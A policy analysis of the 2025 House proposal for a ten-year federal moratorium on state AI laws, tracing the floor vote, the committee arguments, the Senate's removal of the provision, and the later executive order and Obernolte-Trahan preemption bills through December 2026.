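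A yes vote on the bill did not necessarily mean support for the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, posted on X on June 3 that she had not known about the provision and would have voted no if she had. "I didn't know about this clause," she said on June 5 while presiding over a House Oversight Committee hearing on AI, MeriTalk reported. She said she thought she had been voting on taxes, energy and border security. Greene called the moratorium "a pause for 10 years in federalism".

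We can't check what Greene knew on May 22, but her account is plausible given how little anyone said about AI on the floor. It fits poorly with what Speaker Mike Johnson told the House about half an hour before the vote, "Every single Member had a say in this." But Greene is only one member, and her statement can't show how many other Republicans missed the provision or would have opposed it.

If Greene had voted no and every other vote had stayed the same, the bill would have failed 214 to 215. It would also have failed if she had voted "present" or not voted, because a 214 to 214 tie defeats a bill in the House. The same was true of each of the other 214 Republicans who voted yes.

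But the other votes might well have changed. If Greene had voted no and Schweikert had arrived in time to vote yes, the bill would still have failed on a 215 to 215 tie. It would have passed 216 to 215 if Garbarino had also voted yes, or if Harris had switched from "present" to yes. Republican leaders could have held the vote open while they looked for those votes, or brought the bill back another day.

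If Greene had objected before the rule was final, leaders might have dropped the moratorium. They were still changing the bill on the last night before the House vote. Bennie Thompson, a Mississippi Democrat, complained in the Congressional Record that they had just added $12 billion to reimburse Texas for border security. Dropping the moratorium would have cost nothing, though Guthrie and Obernolte would presumably have fought to keep it.

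## Did the arguments hold up, and what became of the House text?

Most of the argument over the moratorium took place in committee, at the May markup, a May 21 subcommittee hearing on AI regulation, and another subcommittee hearing on June 4. The June hearing, held two weeks after the House vote, was officially about AI in communications networks, but members kept returning to the moratorium. Its main defender among the witnesses was Chip Pickering, a former Republican congressman who runs INCOMPAS, a trade association for internet, energy and technology companies.

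### The thousand bills

Supporters argued that the states were producing a patchwork of conflicting rules, citing a figure of 1,000. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's record of the hearing, Pickering told the subcommittee that legislators had introduced "1,000 different pieces of legislation across the 50 States", and credited Obernolte with raising the figure at the markup. In his opening statement, Pickering had called them "1,000 State actions", which makes the bills sound like enacted laws.

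Most of the bills in Pickering's figure never became law. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted or enacted in 2025, roughly a tenth of that figure. Some of these measures put no burden on AI companies. New Jersey adopted a resolution urging companies to make voluntary commitments to protect whistleblowers. New York required its own agencies to publish details of their automated decision tools, and North Dakota made it illegal to stalk or harass someone with an AI-powered robot.

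The low rate of passage doesn't refute the patchwork argument, though. A few demanding laws in large states can cost a company more than a hundred minor ones, and 100 new measures a year would add up to 1,000 in a decade. Opponents of the moratorium also cited large numbers at times. Yvette Clarke said it would sweep away "hundreds of State and local laws", which, if true, would support the claim that a patchwork exists.

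Supporters offered little evidence that the laws conflicted, which is the better question. When Richard Hudson, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, asked about Colorado, Pickering replied that Governor Polis had doubts about his own state's law and then repeated the count of 1,000 bills. Polis's doubts are a reason to think Colorado's law was a bad one, but they don't show that any two states required incompatible things.

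### Who would have gained?

Supporters also argued that AI is interstate commerce, since a company normally builds one model and sells it everywhere. This is a good argument that Congress has the power to set national rules, but it doesn't show that Congress should stop states from regulating AI before it has written those rules.

Pickering argued, more practically, that small companies would suffer most because, unlike large ones, they can't afford compliance staff for every state. Obernolte concluded that the moratorium was "actually anti-Big Tech". Pallone called it "a giant gift to Big Tech".

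Both could be partly right. Compliance has fixed costs, which weigh more on a small firm. But a moratorium covering everyone would also have freed the largest developers from state rules, and INCOMPAS represents both groups. Pickering said its members include "all of the leading American technology companies" as well as startups.

How much a state law hurts small firms depends on how the state writes it. A document from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) describes two California laws that differ in which companies they cover. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and has no size threshold, so startups must comply along with the largest labs. SB 942 requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video, but only from companies with more than a million monthly users. Concern for startups is a reason to object to AB 2013, but the House text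 would have stopped California from enforcing either law.

Supporters also warned that state regulation would cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Guthrie cited Europe, which he thought could no longer compete because of its own regulations. But Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, cited Pickering's own figure that the United States had invested 12 times as much in AI as China in 2024, and Doris Matsui of California noted that her state had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. State laws had evidently not driven investment away by then. This is only modest evidence against the warning, because Colorado's law had not taken effect and a company based in California has to follow other states' rules too.

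### The gap Congress had left

Opponents replied that the states were acting because Congress had not. On May 16 the National Association of Attorneys General sent Speaker Johnson and other congressional leaders a letter opposing the moratorium, signed by 40 attorneys general from both parties, including Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee, Arkansas, Utah and Virginia. The signers objected that the bill would block state protections without replacing them. Attorneys general enforce state law, so they were defending their own powers, but the letter shows that the party-line votes in the House did not reflect opinion among Republicans in the states.

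Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, made a historical version of this argument at the June hearing. In the nineteenth century, railroads charged farmers more for short hauls than they charged large companies to ship across the country. States banned the practice, and Congress later adopted similar protections nationally. Ramzanali said the state laws had not slowed industrialization, and that the moratorium departed from this pattern by removing state protections without "commensurate" federal ones.

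The railroad story is less favorable to the states than he suggested. In *Wabash v. Illinois* (1886), the Supreme Court held that states could not regulate interstate rail rates. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act less than four months later. So a sudden halt to state regulation can push Congress to act, which is roughly what Obernolte expected of the moratorium. But the *Wabash* decision hurt farmers and other shippers, who were already demanding a federal law. A moratorium on AI laws would have relieved the companies with the most lobbyists, leaving them little apparent reason to press Congress to regulate them.

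Obernolte and Pickering answered that laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection would still apply to AI. That answer depends on a disputed reading of the rule of construction. Ramzanali added that general laws do little against a harm nobody can see. He described a firm whose résumé-screening software was rejecting women for computer science jobs. A ban on hiring discrimination already covers that conduct, but he thought people would find out about it through transparency laws.

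### Ten years, or two?

The length of the moratorium was its weakest feature. The text did not bind Congress to Obernolte's assurance that the pause would end early, and some people who agreed with him about preemption would not accept ten years. They included Polis, who wanted two to four years, and Scott Peters, a California Democrat on the committee.

Peters told Pickering at the June hearing that AI needed "one Federal standard" and that regulation by 50 states, plus counties and cities, was "nuts". But he objected that supporters of the moratorium talked about urgency while giving Congress a decade to act. "That is a ban," he said. "That is not a moratorium. A moratorium is 2 years." He thought the deadline should be the end of the current Congress, about a year and a half away.

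Pickering hardly resisted a shorter pause. He said it could be "10 years or something less than 10 years", so long as Congress had time to write a national framework. Since the moratorium's leading industry witness was flexible about its length, House Republicans could probably have shortened it without giving up much. A shorter moratorium might not have won Peters's vote on a bill that also cut Medicaid, but it would have removed his main objection to the provision.

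Pickering also offered a precedent that fits better than the internet tax moratorium. The budget reconciliation act of 1993 created spectrum auctions and barred states from regulating the entry and rates of wireless carriers, so Congress had combined preemption with a budget bill before. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, however, the 1993 preemption came with auctions that raised money, and it covered carriers that the Federal Communications Commission already regulated.

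Events since then support the critics on timing. By December 2026 Congress had passed neither a general AI law nor a preemption statute. If the House text had become law, states would have gone 17 months without enforcing their AI laws, with no federal replacement. Congress might have acted differently with a moratorium in force, but it is also about to miss Peters's deadline of January 2027.

### What the Senate did with it

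The Senate replaced the House's flat ban with a condition on broadband money. Under the text that Cruz's Commerce Committee published on June 5, a state that enforced its AI laws would have lost access to the $42 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which funds the extension of high-speed internet. A condition on grants is more clearly connected to federal spending than a ban is, which helped with the Byrd rule. Cruz later limited the condition to a new $500 million for BEAD, separate from the $500 million that the House had given the Commerce Department for its computers.

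The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised on June 21 that the Senate's version, which Cruz had rebuilt around grants, could stay in the bill. Within days she asked him to rewrite the provision so that it clearly left the original $42 billion alone. Her advice concerned only the Senate's version, so we can't tell from it whether section 43201(c) would have survived as the House wrote it. Cruz's decision to rebuild the provision suggests he doubted it would.

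On June 29, Cruz agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. The exemptions applied only if a state law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, arguing that Congress should pass its own protections before blocking the states'.

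Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to strike the moratorium, according to The Washington Post, as cited in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to strike, and he had not changed his mind about state AI laws. Once the compromise had collapsed, senators who liked the idea had little reason to go on record for a losing cause. Still, Cruz could not find a Senate majority to keep the provision, even with 53 Republicans.

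The Senate passed the rest of the bill later that day, 51 to 50. The House accepted the Senate's version on July 3, 218 to 214. Guthrie and Obernolte both voted for it, although it no longer contained the provision they had called necessary to protect the Commerce Department's AI money.

### An executive order in place of a statute

The push for preemption resumed within months. In November 2025, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). On December 11, he signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some BEAD money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency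 Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The order kept the House's aim and the Senate's use of broadband money. It dropped the ten-year term and the ban, because a president can't suspend a state law by order. The government must instead persuade a court that the law is invalid, or make it expensive for the state to keep. Alan Butler, the director of EPIC, a privacy group, has argued that the president has no authority to eliminate state AI laws. Democratic senators Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz introduced a bill to repeal the order. In *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, Murphy's office presents the bill as a way to stop Washington from withholding money from states.

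Colorado is the closest test of this approach. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 before any court ruled. Opponents of preemption can point out that a state fixed an unpopular law without a moratorium, though supporters can reply that it did so under federal pressure. Governor Jared Polis had been unhappy with the law long before the lawsuits, so they can't fully explain why the state replaced it.

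In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission tried another way to limit state AI laws. It asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte released a very different proposal with Lori Trahan, the Democrat who had offered the last motion against the House budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have preempted for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Laws on how people use or deploy AI would have stayed in force.

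Much of this reads like a reply to the criticisms made in 2025. The bill now included the word "specifically", which defenders of the moratorium had read into the House text. Its three-year term matched the original length of the internet tax moratorium and fell within Polis's range. The House text would have stopped New York City's audits of hiring software, but the new bill would apparently have let them continue because they concern the use of AI. Peters joined in releasing the draft exactly a year after telling Pickering that ten years was a ban.

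The draft's biggest change was to add federal rules. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the draft defined as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plan had to explain how the company protected its models from theft and handled the danger of a model escaping oversight. Penalties could reach $1 million a day.

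These duties closely resemble laws in California, New York and Illinois, whose legislatures all passed them after the House voted for the moratorium. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" those laws. That supports Matsui's argument at the June 2025 hearing that Congress should learn from the states. If the House text had become law, states could still have passed such laws, but they would have had much less reason to, and Congress would have had fewer state laws to draw on.

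Many critics of the moratorium also disliked the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it turned a floor for state AI legislation "into a federal ceiling". Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* objected to leaving oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its preemption was broad enough to make it harmful on balance. This objection is harder to answer than the ones the House faced in 2025. When the federal rules cover catastrophic risk and the preemption covers all of model development, states lose power over subjects that Congress still hasn't addressed,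 such as training-data summaries, on which California has a rule.

### Preemption in December 2026

The sponsors narrowed the bill again before introducing it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Section 9 would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes this as matching preemption to the functions that the federal law would take over. The bill expressly preserves generally applicable laws, rules for businesses that use AI, and laws protecting minors. State attorneys general could also choose to enforce the federal duties, a role the 2025 moratorium did not give them.

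The narrowing won over at least one opponent of the June draft, the consumer group Public Knowledge, which endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

The bill went to Guthrie's committee, among others, and has not become law. It will expire with the current Congress in early January, when Democrats take control of the House. On November 19, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. That would reverse the House's 2025 approach, which mainly targeted the strictest state laws. Someone, probably a court, would also have to decide which of two different safety laws is more protective.
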